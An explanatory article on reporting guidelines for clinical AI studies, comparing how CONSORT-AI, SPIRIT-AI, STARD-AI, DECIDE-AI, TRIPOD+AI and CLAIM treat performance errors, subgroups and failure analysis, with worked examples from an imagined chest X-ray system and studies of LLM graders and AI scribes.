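# Reporting guidelines for clinical machine-learning studies and the case for reporting failures

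## Reporting guidelines and the studies they cover

A reporting guideline sets out what the published report of a medical study must contain, usually as a checklist written by a group of experts. Medicine has long had such checklists for randomised trials, diagnostic tests and prediction models. Most of the versions for artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2020 or later. They apply to studies of software that, for example, reads scans or estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital. Several cover the system's errors and its performance in different groups of patients, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

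Reporting guidelines are needed because doctors deciding whether to trust an AI system, for example one that reads chest X-rays, did not see it tested and must rely on the paper. Collins (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, described the paper as "often the only tangible evidence that the study was ever done". If the developers threw out every blurred image before they measured accuracy, the resulting figure will overstate the system's accuracy, and even an expert reader cannot discover the exclusion if the paper omits it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) warns that poor reporting can hide flaws in a study's design or data that would harm patients once a hospital adopted the model. The statistician Douglas Altman wrote in 1996 that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

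### From CONSORT to the AI versions

Altman was writing about randomised trials, in which chance determines who gets the new treatment. Two 1994 initiatives to improve trial reports led to CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, in 1996. Revisions followed in 2001 and 2010, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current list of 30 items.

Some evidence suggests that CONSORT improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items than journals that did not. The comparison cannot prove that the checklist was the cause, since journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful trialists.

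Other kinds of study have their own checklists. STARD covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which measure how well a test's results agree with the best available method of determining whether each patient has the disease. TRIPOD, published in 2015, covers models that estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now or will develop one later. It was written mainly for regression, which produces a formula with a weight for each predictor, and a paper can print that formula in full. A neural network can't be written out this way, and Collins and colleagues point out that sometimes even the predictors it uses are unclear. Their TRIPOD+AI replaced the 2015 checklist in 2024 and covers both regression and machine learning.

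Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues searched the main American trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 registered trials of AI (*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, 2020). Sixty-two were complete, seven had published results, and only two of those seven referred to CONSORT. The team responded with CONSORT-AI, a set of items that trialists report in addition to the general CONSORT list.

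The general CONSORT list has been revised since CONSORT-AI was published. CONSORT-AI uses the 2010 item numbers, so the version of the algorithm belongs under item 5, "interventions". In the 2025 list, item 5 covers funding and conflicts of interest, and the intervention has moved to item 13. Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to keep using the existing extensions until their developers have aligned them with the new list.

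### One system, from development to trial

A system might check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and alerts the doctor when the score is above a chosen threshold.

The developers of a tool that detects collapsed lungs might begin with 200,000 old X-rays from two hospitals, each labeled "collapsed lung" or "none". They train a neural network on most of the images and hold back the rest for testing. A paper on this work falls under TRIPOD+AI, whose 27 items cover studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model. Readers need to know whose X-rays these were, where the labels came from, and how the developers kept the two sets apart. According to the TRIPOD+AI glossary, no patient should appear in both sets. A network that has trained on one X-ray of a patient may do better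 on that patient's next X-ray than on a new patient's.

The next stage is retrospective accuracy testing. The developers, or preferably somebody else, freeze the system and run it on archived images from hospitals that weren't involved in the training. They compare its alerts with a reference standard, such as a CT scan or the joint judgment of several radiologists. The test doesn't affect anyone's care because the images come from past patients. The guideline for these studies is STARD-AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to the general STARD list of 2015 after consulting more than 240 people. They encourage authors to describe their datasets, the AI test and how they evaluated it, and to address algorithmic bias and fairness.

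The border with TRIPOD+AI is blurred. A study that evaluates a diagnostic model could reasonably follow either guideline, and because this study concerns images, CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, would fit too. In *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) found 27 guidelines for AI in healthcare from 2020 to 2025, including newer ones for large language models and chatbots.

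DECIDE-AI covers the early live use of a system, such as when a hospital turns on an X-ray alert in its emergency department for a few weeks with real patients. Good results on archived images don't show how the system will work there. Doctors may ignore a correct alert or follow a wrong one, and the portable X-ray machine in the resuscitation room may produce images unlike anything in the training set. A study of this size can rarely show that patients fare better. Its main use is to find out whether the system is safe enough to test on a larger scale and whether staff can work with it. The guideline's scope includes safety and "human factors", meaning the way people and the tool affect each other's work. It applies to any study at this stage, whatever the design.

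The next stage is the randomised trial, in which investigators randomly assign patients to have their X-rays read with or without the system's help and compare, for example, how long each group waited for treatment. A trial produces two documents, each with its own guideline. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan that investigators write before the first patient enters, and *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists 15 items for it. CONSORT-AI, with 14 items, covers the report written afterwards. Readers can compare the protocol with the report to check whether the investigators did what they had planned, and can see if, for example, a planned analysis of the system's errors is missing.

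Few systems had completed every stage of evaluation when Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020. Most of the published evidence came from early validation on a computer, without live patients.

### Reading an accuracy result

Suppose the accuracy study of the imagined system used 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a collapsed lung.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alerts | 90 | 45 | 135 |
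| System gives no alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Each comes from a single column of the table, so neither changes just because the condition becomes rarer, but the chance that an alert is right falls. In this study, 90 of 135 alerts were right, or two in three. On a ward where only 1% of patients had a collapsed lung, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield about 9 correct alerts and 50 false ones for every 1,000 patients.

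Both measures also depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the system catches more collapsed lungs and raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often quote the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the system scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it:

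AUC = P(S₁ > S₀)

where S₁ is the score of the patient with the condition and S₀ the score of the patient without it, and a tie counts as half. The table's patients form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the patient with the collapsed lung has the higher score in 86,400 of them, the AUC is 0.96; random guessing would give 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters. A system could halve every score and keep its AUC, although patients whose risk it had put at 40% would now appear to have a risk of 20%. Whether the stated probabilities match what happens to patients is a separate property, calibration, and an AUC alone gives no information about it.

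All these figures are estimates from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For a sensitivity of 90 out of 100, the interval runs from roughly 83% to 94% by Wilson's method, one of several. If the study had included only 10 patients with a collapsed lung and the system had caught 9, the sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 60% to 98%.

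The interval does not account for bias. If the developers discarded the blurred images, the estimate is biased, and a larger sample of sharp images would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### How experts settled the CONSORT-AI items

To decide what belonged on CONSORT-AI's minimum list, Liu and colleagues drew 29 candidate items from the few published AI trials, an earlier review of deep learning in medical imaging, and consultation with experts.

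In September 2019, 169 people were invited to a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals separately and then rate them again in a later round. The group included clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators, company representatives and patients. Participants scored each item from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical). The first round drew 103 responses and the second drew 91. Participants also proposed 12 further items.

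In January 2020, 31 people met in Birmingham for two days to discuss all 41 items. They reworded some and voted anonymously on keypads. The organisers had decided beforehand that an item needed 80% of the vote. The meeting produced 14 new items. Thirty-four people then tried out the draft checklist, after which the team changed only the wording.

The procedure guards against one person's pet concern shaping the list, and the anonymous vote makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. The resulting list reflects informed opinion about what readers need. Nobody had tested whether reporting a given item leads to better decisions about AI systems, and the seven published trials were too few to test it. An 80% threshold also favours items that few people oppose, so a topic's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is unimportant. Other groups handle voting differently. The polls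 at the CONSORT 2025 meeting, for example, were advisory and had no formal threshold.

### Disclosure, method, bias and law

People often confuse reporting guidelines with guidance on analysing data, tools for judging bias, and legal requirements. The blurred X-rays show how these differ.

CONSORT-AI requires investigators to describe how they assessed and handled poor-quality input data. Stating that they deleted every blurred image would satisfy this item. Advice on whether to delete such images, and what to do instead, belongs in guidance on analysis, which statisticians publish separately. Such guidance includes papers on how many patients a study needs to develop or test a prediction model.

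A risk-of-bias tool is for people appraising a finished study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. It has 16 questions about model development and 18 about evaluation. One is whether the inclusions and exclusions left a representative dataset. An assessor would probably answer "no" for the X-ray study, and could do so only because the researchers had disclosed the deletion.

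Legal requirements bind manufacturers or hospitals, and a regulator can enforce them by keeping a product off the market. Reporting guidelines are not legally binding, but journals give them some force. Many journals endorse them, and some will not consider a manuscript without a completed checklist.

Even specialists often confuse reporting guidelines with tools for assessing study quality. Vinay and colleagues, for example, list PROBAST+AI, an assessment tool, as a "reporting guideline" in their table. More often, researchers turn a reporting checklist into a quality score. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object that such scores have no agreed meaning, because one team calls a paper well reported at 70% of the items while another requires 80%. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools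 for assessing quality*, acknowledges having done something similar, using a total score that gave every item equal weight. Omitting a funding statement then lowers the score as much as omitting how the investigators chose their patients. Bad research could even get a perfect score, for instance if the investigators fully reported that they had tested their system on the same images they used to train it.

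Still, a duty to disclose may influence what researchers do. Hopewell and colleagues expect the checklist to help investigators by pointing out issues to consider in advance, although they do not recommend how to design or analyse a trial. A team that knows it will have to account for its blurred images has a reason to think about them before the study starts. The pressure is mild, though, because Hopewell and colleagues also encourage authors to acknowledge what they did not do, and acknowledging a missing analysis takes much less work than doing it.

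## What counts as a failure of a clinical AI system

In the CONSORT-AI glossary, Liu and colleagues define a performance error as an instance in which the AI system fails to perform as expected. They leave it to investigators to specify what counts as an error, preferably on the basis of earlier evidence. Their examples range from a small drop in accuracy to a wrong prediction or no output at all.

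The word "expected" is ambiguous. The imagined X-ray system missed 10 of 100 collapsed lungs. If its developers had predicted a sensitivity of 90%, it performed exactly as expected, although it was wrong about ten patients. A failure case is a particular patient, image or conversation for which the system made a wrong prediction or gave no output, whereas a drop in accuracy shows up only across a group. Investigators still have to choose which wrong predictions to count. Counting only missed collapsed lungs would give 10 failure cases among the 1,000 patients, and counting false alerts as well would give 55.

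Four members of the CONSORT-AI group later helped write a different definition. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, including one that could cause harm if nobody detects it in time. It also counts correct outputs that clearly come from a flawed decision process, because these signal a high risk of future errors. It defines a failure mode as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. For example, a system that misses one collapsed lung has made an error. If it repeatedly misses them on images from portable machines, it has a failure mode, and a hospital that knows this can have a radiologist read those images first.

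The two definitions mostly agree, but each explicitly includes a case the other does not. CONSORT-AI counts a system that gives no output, which fits awkwardly under "inaccurate output". The audit paper counts a right answer reached for a bad reason, which CONSORT-AI leaves investigators to classify.

### Errors, harm and users' mistakes

An adverse event is harm that a patient suffers during care, whatever its cause. If the system misses a collapsed lung and the doctor sends the patient home, where her breathing gets worse, the case involves both an error and an adverse event. If the doctor spots the collapsed lung anyway, the error is a near miss, which is an error that could have harmed the patient but was caught in time. An adverse event can also happen without an AI error, for example when the system correctly detects the collapsed lung but the patient gets an infection from the tube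 that drains the air.

Users make mistakes too. A radiographer might upload the previous patient's X-ray, which the system reads correctly, and the alert then appears in the wrong patient's record. Liu and colleagues want trial reports to describe how users handle the input data, partly because readers otherwise can't tell whether the AI made an error or a person departed from the instructions. This matters because a hospital can retrain its radiographers but usually cannot change the algorithm. The audit paper warns that staff who don't understand an AI system may blame its design for every error. Users can also be blamed wrongly, since the fault may lie in the upload screen if many radiographers upload the wrong image.

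Near misses are easy to overlook because nobody came to harm, but the next error of the same kind may not be caught. In the audit paper, Liu and colleagues suggest ranking risks by severity, frequency and the chance existing checks would catch them. An audit they describe, of a hip-fracture detector, left out the last factor because staff could not easily have detected most of the risks in their normal work.

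### Four hard cases

A system can give the right answer for a bad reason. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network that already had European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. They also cropped the ink out of the marked images.

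| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles wrongly flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 |

The ink cut specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Differences between patients can't explain the change, because the same moles appeared in each set, and heat maps also suggested that the ink influenced the network's decisions. The researchers suggest that the network learned to associate ink with cancer because many of the melanomas in the training images had ink around them. That would be a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the network. Ink may not be the only problem, since the network also did better on the cropped images than on the never-inked ones.

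The network missed one melanoma on the clean image but classified it correctly after someone drew on the skin with ink. A normal accuracy table would record that as a success. Under the audit paper's definition, it is an error if the ink clearly caused the answer, but a doctor who sees only the answer cannot know whether it did. The researchers found the problem by comparing several images of the same mole, which few studies can do for every patient. It therefore makes more sense to report the ink as a failure mode, with its conditions and its effect on specificity, than to try to count each lucky answer as an error.

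CONSORT-AI gives a scan that the system rejects as an example of a performance error. Yet some systems reject unreadable images by design, which is safer than guessing. CONSORT-AI also lets trialists set minimum standards for image quality, so a report could count the same blurred X-ray as an exclusion if the check came before randomisation. How rejected images are counted can change the results considerably. Suppose the hospital had sent the X-ray system 1,040 images and the system had rejected 40, of which 8 showed a collapsed lung. Its sensitivity is 90% among the images it read (90 of 100), but 83% if the rejected images count as misses (90 of 108). Whichever figure a study reports, readers also need the number of rejected images and what happened to those patients.

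A wrong output that a clinician overrules is a near miss, but it is still a performance error. A study that recorded only errors that reached patients would partly measure how alert the clinicians were, so the same system could look worse on a night shift. Investigators need a reference standard to establish that the clinician was right, because clinicians sometimes overrule correct outputs.

A patient may lose as much when a doctor ignores a correct output as when the system makes an error, although only the latter is a performance error. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American doctors six written cases each: two without AI, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' treatment plans, but they often left out GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. If they had included everything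 it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their own answers and GPT-5.4's. A trial of an accurate system could therefore show little benefit, and a list of the system's errors would not explain why. For this reason, CONSORT-AI also has trialists report how the outputs contributed to decisions and where doctors departed from the intended procedure.

### Errors in free text

All four cases depend on knowing the right output, which is much harder for a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. A nonsensical reply is plainly an error, but a fluent reply that steers the patient slightly wrong is difficult to identify, and investigators have no obvious way to verify the error in a trial. They could instead report harmful effects of the therapy, including whether some groups suffer more of them, although these may also be hard to detect.

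One way to test a medical language model is to grade its answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, the typical answer had 12 criteria. About 70% of the criteria described content that an answer should include, so a grader could mark down an answer for leaving out a warning even if everything in it was true.

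Doctors do not always agree on the verdicts. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two doctors who each pass 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors judged whether answers from five models were correct. They agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, but kappa was between 0.56 and 0.66.

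*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because such problems explained about 3% of the variation. Narrower scoring questions also seem to help. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that, across repeated consultations, scores on specific items, such as whether the AI asked about warning signs, were more reproducible than broad ratings, such as how clearly it explained things.

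### Grading advice by the harm it could do

Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems on their own, and their study shows how much work it takes to define an error in free text. The team started with 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice about a patient. Doctors chose ten cases in each of ten specialties that had enough detail and clinical significance, and changed anything that might identify the patients.

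Eight language models then proposed actions, both good and bad, that a doctor might take in each case. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 or more means that a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Ratings in between are uncertain and don't count as harm. Severity increases towards the ends of the scale, and the team classed an error as severe only when all three doctors did.

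The study focused on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Checking only for false or dangerous statements would have missed most of these errors. For comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

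Wu and colleagues report that the doctors agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but this figure uses a lenient definition of agreement. Ratings counted as agreeing if they fell within a three-point range, so 7, 8 and 9 agreed even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. On a stricter measure, where at most one doctor differed and only by a point, agreement was 84%. The grading of omissions was harsh, because an action that an answer implied but did not state often counted as missing. The results are best read as a comparison between systems on selected cases, not as an estimate of how often AI advice harms patients.

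### Models as graders

Doctors' time is expensive, so Wu and colleagues used other language models to match each answer to the list of actions. On 1,410 test judgments, the kappa for agreement between the automated grader and doctors was 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the doctors themselves.

That grader had a list to work from, but graders do much worse when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one known error, and measured how often a model grader gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight grader designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63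 when a fact was missing. Having the model list the facts from the conversation and check each one against the note helped. But the more sensitive of two methods that did this still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. A study with an open-ended model grader may therefore report few omissions because the grader missed them.

Model graders can also report too many errors. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of mental health summaries, a model reported on average 4.3 more errors per summary than a human annotator upheld. Much of the gap came from one summary, for which the model reported 100 errors and the annotator upheld 5. The model still ranked the summaries in much the same order as the annotator (rank correlation 0.77). Such a grader may be good enough to choose the better of two systems, but a human should check the error rates it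 produces before they go into a safety report.

Human graders are also an imperfect standard. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of models came closer to the original expert scores than a second human panel did, although that human panel rescored only 30 cases. The models' agreement with the experts on safety was modest (weighted kappa 0.33).

### How the definition changes the error rate

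In studies of AI-written notes, a hallucination is a statement that the source does not support. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because the models and tasks differ and partly because researchers count hallucinations differently.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested prompts for their own note-writing product in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Their results give different failure rates for the same 450 notes, depending on which errors are counted. Two doctors checked every sentence of the notes against the transcripts, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Only 84 of these, or 0.65% of all sentences, could have changed the patient's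 diagnosis or treatment. But the doctors also found 1,712 relevant transcript sentences that the notes had left out. Counting these omissions and all the hallucinations gives about four errors per note.

The standard of proof matters even more. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one that seemed important. A possible error counted only if the panel could not defensibly explain it away, for example as a reasonable inference or a trivial slip. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one failure. In one, a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies and the answer was inaudible in the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. That could lead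 a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Other cases are more debatable. When a patient said the pain "started yesterday", one scribe wrote a calendar date. A scribe in a real clinic would know the date of the visit, and might also have the patient's name and sex on file. Excluding invented dates and identities from the count lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues, who work at a company that evaluates AI, then repeated the review on about a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction, keeping the reviewing model and its settings the same. The model upheld 9.3% of 1,295 possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure.

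Clinicians' checks did not settle which standard is right. One of the study's authors, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 errors from the strict count, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also upheld all 13 of the errors they saw that the strict count had rejected. The strict count may therefore leave out many real failures, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever a reviewer presents as an error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot rule out the second explanation.

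## What each guideline asks about errors and subgroups

After defining an error, investigators must decide whether to study the errors they find and how much of that work to publish. Under CONSORT-AI, authors who did no error analysis should explain why, whereas authors following STARD-AI can leave the subject out. The table compares the main items on errors and subgroups in six guidelines.

| Guideline and item | Kind of study | Short wording | What the item binds authors to do |
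|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI 22 (2020) | Protocol of a randomised trial | "any plans to identify and analyze performance errors" | Plan an analysis, or justify having no plan |
| CONSORT-AI 19 (2020) | Report of a randomised trial | "results of any analysis of performance errors and how errors were identified" | Report an analysis, or justify its absence |
| DECIDE-AI 13a (2022) | Early live use | "significant errors/malfunctions", with their rate, causes and possible effects | List them, or say why nobody looked for them |
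| DECIDE-AI VIII (2022) | Early live use | Differences in the main outcomes between "pre-specified subgroups" | Report the subgroups chosen in advance |
| TRIPOD+AI 23a (2024) | Development or evaluation of a prediction model | Performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups" | Report key subgroups, which the authors choose |
| CLAIM 39 (2024) | AI in medical imaging | "Failure analysis of incorrectly classified cases" | Answer yes, no or not applicable, preferably with a reason for the last two |
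| STARD-AI 23 (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Error analysis, and bias and fairness assessments, "if undertaken" | Report an analysis only if they did one |

### Three meanings of "require"

Under item 19 of CONSORT-AI, trialists should report the results of an error analysis or justify having none. Whether that makes the analysis a requirement depends on what "requires" means, and Liu and colleagues use the word loosely. They call their items "minimum requirements" and say that item 19 "requires specification of any plans to analyse performance errors", but plans belong in the trial protocol, which SPIRIT-AI covers.

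For the imagined X-ray system, the word could mean different things. Under a rule to *disclose if done*, developers would have to publish any analysis they had done of the system's errors, but they could choose not to do one. Under a rule to *do or justify*, they would have to publish an analysis or explain why they had not done one. Under a rule to *do before use*, the system could not be used on patients until somebody had analysed its errors, even if the developers had good reasons for not doing so.

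STARD-AI item 23 requires studies to disclose an analysis only if they did one. The CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI items require trials to do the analysis or justify not doing it. None of the six guidelines requires the analysis to be done before the model is used.

Several of the guidelines are explicitly not meant to control how researchers work. Collins and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". Cruz Rivera and colleagues likewise did not want SPIRIT-AI to dictate the methods of AI trials. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) write in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, which introduced DECIDE-AI, that reporting guidelines are "not intended to guide research conduct".

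Some of the experts Vasey and colleagues consulted thought the DECIDE-AI checklist demanded too much evaluation for a single paper. Vasey and colleagues replied that a team that did not study learning curves, which show how users' performance changes as they gain experience with a system, can satisfy that item by saying so and giving its reasons. The same principle applies to the rest of the checklist. TRIPOD+AI has a milder general rule that authors should state clearly when they cannot address an item because the information is unknown or irrelevant.

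An editor who rejects a trial report solely because it lacks an error analysis is going beyond CONSORT-AI. The editor can use the guideline to insist on a reason for the omission, then decide whether that reason is good enough to publish the report without the analysis.

### Randomised trials: a plan, then a result

Investigators state in the protocol how they intend to find and analyse errors (SPIRIT-AI item 22) and give the results in the report (CONSORT-AI item 19). At either stage, they can instead justify not doing so. In both papers, the checklist has "justify why not", while the heading above the explanation has "explain why not". The difference could matter, since running out of money would explain a missing analysis but hardly justify it. However, because both papers use the two versions side by side, the experts probably didn't intend a distinction.

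Under Item 19, investigators should also report how they identified errors, because the method limits which kinds they could find. If the doctors in a trial of the X-ray system checked only the images that had triggered an alert, they would find false alerts but not the collapsed lungs that the system had missed. A report that gave only the number of errors would then make the system look safer than it was.

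The item leaves the depth of the analysis to the investigators and doesn't require them to grade errors by severity, look for causes or compare groups of patients. The accompanying explanation also recommends discussing what the results imply and "defining risk mitigation strategies", such as having a radiologist read every image from a portable machine. A brief paragraph with the number of errors, the method of finding them and a comment on their importance would probably satisfy the item.

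Item 19 appears under "Harms" in the CONSORT list, next to the general request for all important harms in each group. This puts errors in the section readers consult about safety, even when a doctor caught the error and no patient was harmed. But trial teams usually collect harms by recording what happens to patients. Those records would omit cases where the system missed a collapsed lung but a doctor spotted it, so teams need a separate way to find errors.

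Other items determine how far readers can rely on an error analysis. Authors must state which version of the algorithm they tested and whether it changed during the trial, since an analysis of one version may not apply to the next. If a system keeps learning from new data after release, an error analysis could be out of date before it is published. Liu and colleagues left out such systems because in 2020 they knew of no tangible examples in healthcare, but said they would return to the subject in a later version of the guideline.

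The item on poor-quality or missing input data is also relevant, because CONSORT-AI counts a failure to produce an output as a performance error. At the consensus meeting, only 77% voted to include the item in CONSORT-AI, short of the 80% needed, and 73% voted for the matching SPIRIT-AI item. After the group reworded them, both passed with 97%. Authors now have to report how much data was missing and what happened to patients whose data fell below the minimum standard. For the X-ray system, that would show whether patients with unreadable images waited longer for treatment.

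### Early live use: the most detailed list

DECIDE-AI has the most detailed items on errors. It asks authors to describe in the methods section how they defined and identified significant errors and malfunctions. In the results, it asks them to list each one with its rate, its apparent cause, whether it could be corrected and its potential effects on care. In the discussion, it asks them to consider what the errors mean for patients and whether the risk can be reduced.

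The list covers more than the algorithm. Vasey and colleagues define an AI system as the algorithm together with its supporting software and hardware, and they also ask for errors by users. If a hospital tried out the X-ray system in its emergency department for a month, the report might include entries such as these:

| What went wrong | How often | Apparent cause | Could staff correct it? | Possible effect |
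|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lung | 4 of 40 cases | Small collapses on portable images | No | Patient sent home without treatment |
| Alert over an hour late | 9 of 60 alerts | Hospital network | Yes | Delayed treatment |
| Alert in the wrong patient's record | 2 of 600 uploads | Radiographer chose the wrong name | Yes | Unnecessary second X-ray |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the wider scope is useful. Only the missed collapsed lungs clearly come from the algorithm, and retraining it would not speed up the network.

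Authors also report risks to patients and any harm they observed, including indirect harm, such as when a false alert takes a doctor away from a sicker patient. Another item covers cases in which users didn't follow the system's recommendations, and why. If the developers changed the system during the study, the authors give the date, the reason and any change in outcomes afterwards. For example, if a hospital fixed its network to speed up alerts, readers can check whether the alerts then arrived faster.

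The items still leave room for selective reporting. Each study team decides which errors are "significant", and a team that counted only errors followed by a death could report very few. The methods section must state the definition, so readers can at least see when it is narrow.

DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability, the extent to which people can understand why a system produced an output. The experts discussed including one but left it out because there was no accepted way to measure interpretability and some of them doubted its practical value. As a result, if a network correctly flagged a melanoma only because a surgeon had drawn on the skin, the list of errors might never include that case. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that consensus methods tend to be conservative because only widely accepted ideas get enough votes.

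When the X-ray system moved on to a randomised trial, CONSORT-AI would become the main guideline, and the trial report could give much less detail about the system's errors. The report could still use the DECIDE-AI headings, because CONSORT-AI sets a minimum, and Liu and colleagues see value in reporting more than the checklist contains.

### Accuracy and imaging studies

A research team filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for its paper on an AI system it had tested on acoustic data. In that copy, item 23 calls for "Details of any performance error analysis, and algorithmic bias and fairness assessments if undertaken". The team gave a location in its paper for most items but left item 23 blank. The blank was acceptable if the team had done no such analysis, but a reader can't tell from the form whether it had, because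 there is no space for answering "not done".

The item is in the checklist's methods section, and no results item specifically covers error analysis. Authors must include a table comparing the system's outputs with the reference standard. For the imagined accuracy study, this would show 10 missed collapsed lungs and 45 false alerts, but not which patients these were or what they had in common. Other items require authors to report how severe the disease was among those who had it and what conditions the other patients had. A reader could learn from these that most of the collapsed lungs in the study were large, but not whether the system missed the small ones.

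Another STARD-AI item covers whether the system's outputs are stored and available for checking. Available outputs could partly make up for a missing error analysis, since other researchers who also had the images and the reference standard could review the failures themselves. The outputs would be of little use if the hospital could not share the images.

Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI in September 2025, five years after CONSORT-AI, but its condition is weaker. Seven of its 13 named authors had also worked on CONSORT-AI, so the group must have known of the stricter wording. Asking for a one-sentence reason when errors are not analysed would have added very little work. It would also have met one argument for the weaker version, which is that most systems in early accuracy studies never reach a patient and a detailed review of their errors might waste specialists' time. Vinay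 and colleagues also criticise STARD-AI for its length and for not giving authors detailed instructions.

CLAIM, the checklist for medical imaging, asks authors to state what they left out. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, updated the list after 72 panel members completed a survey. Authors now answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each of its 44 items. Item 39 is "Failure analysis of incorrectly classified cases", and a team that did none should answer "no". Tejani and colleagues encourage authors to explain a "no" but do not require it, so the item falls between "disclose if done" and "do or justify". The item works only if the journal publishes the completed form or a reviewer reads it.

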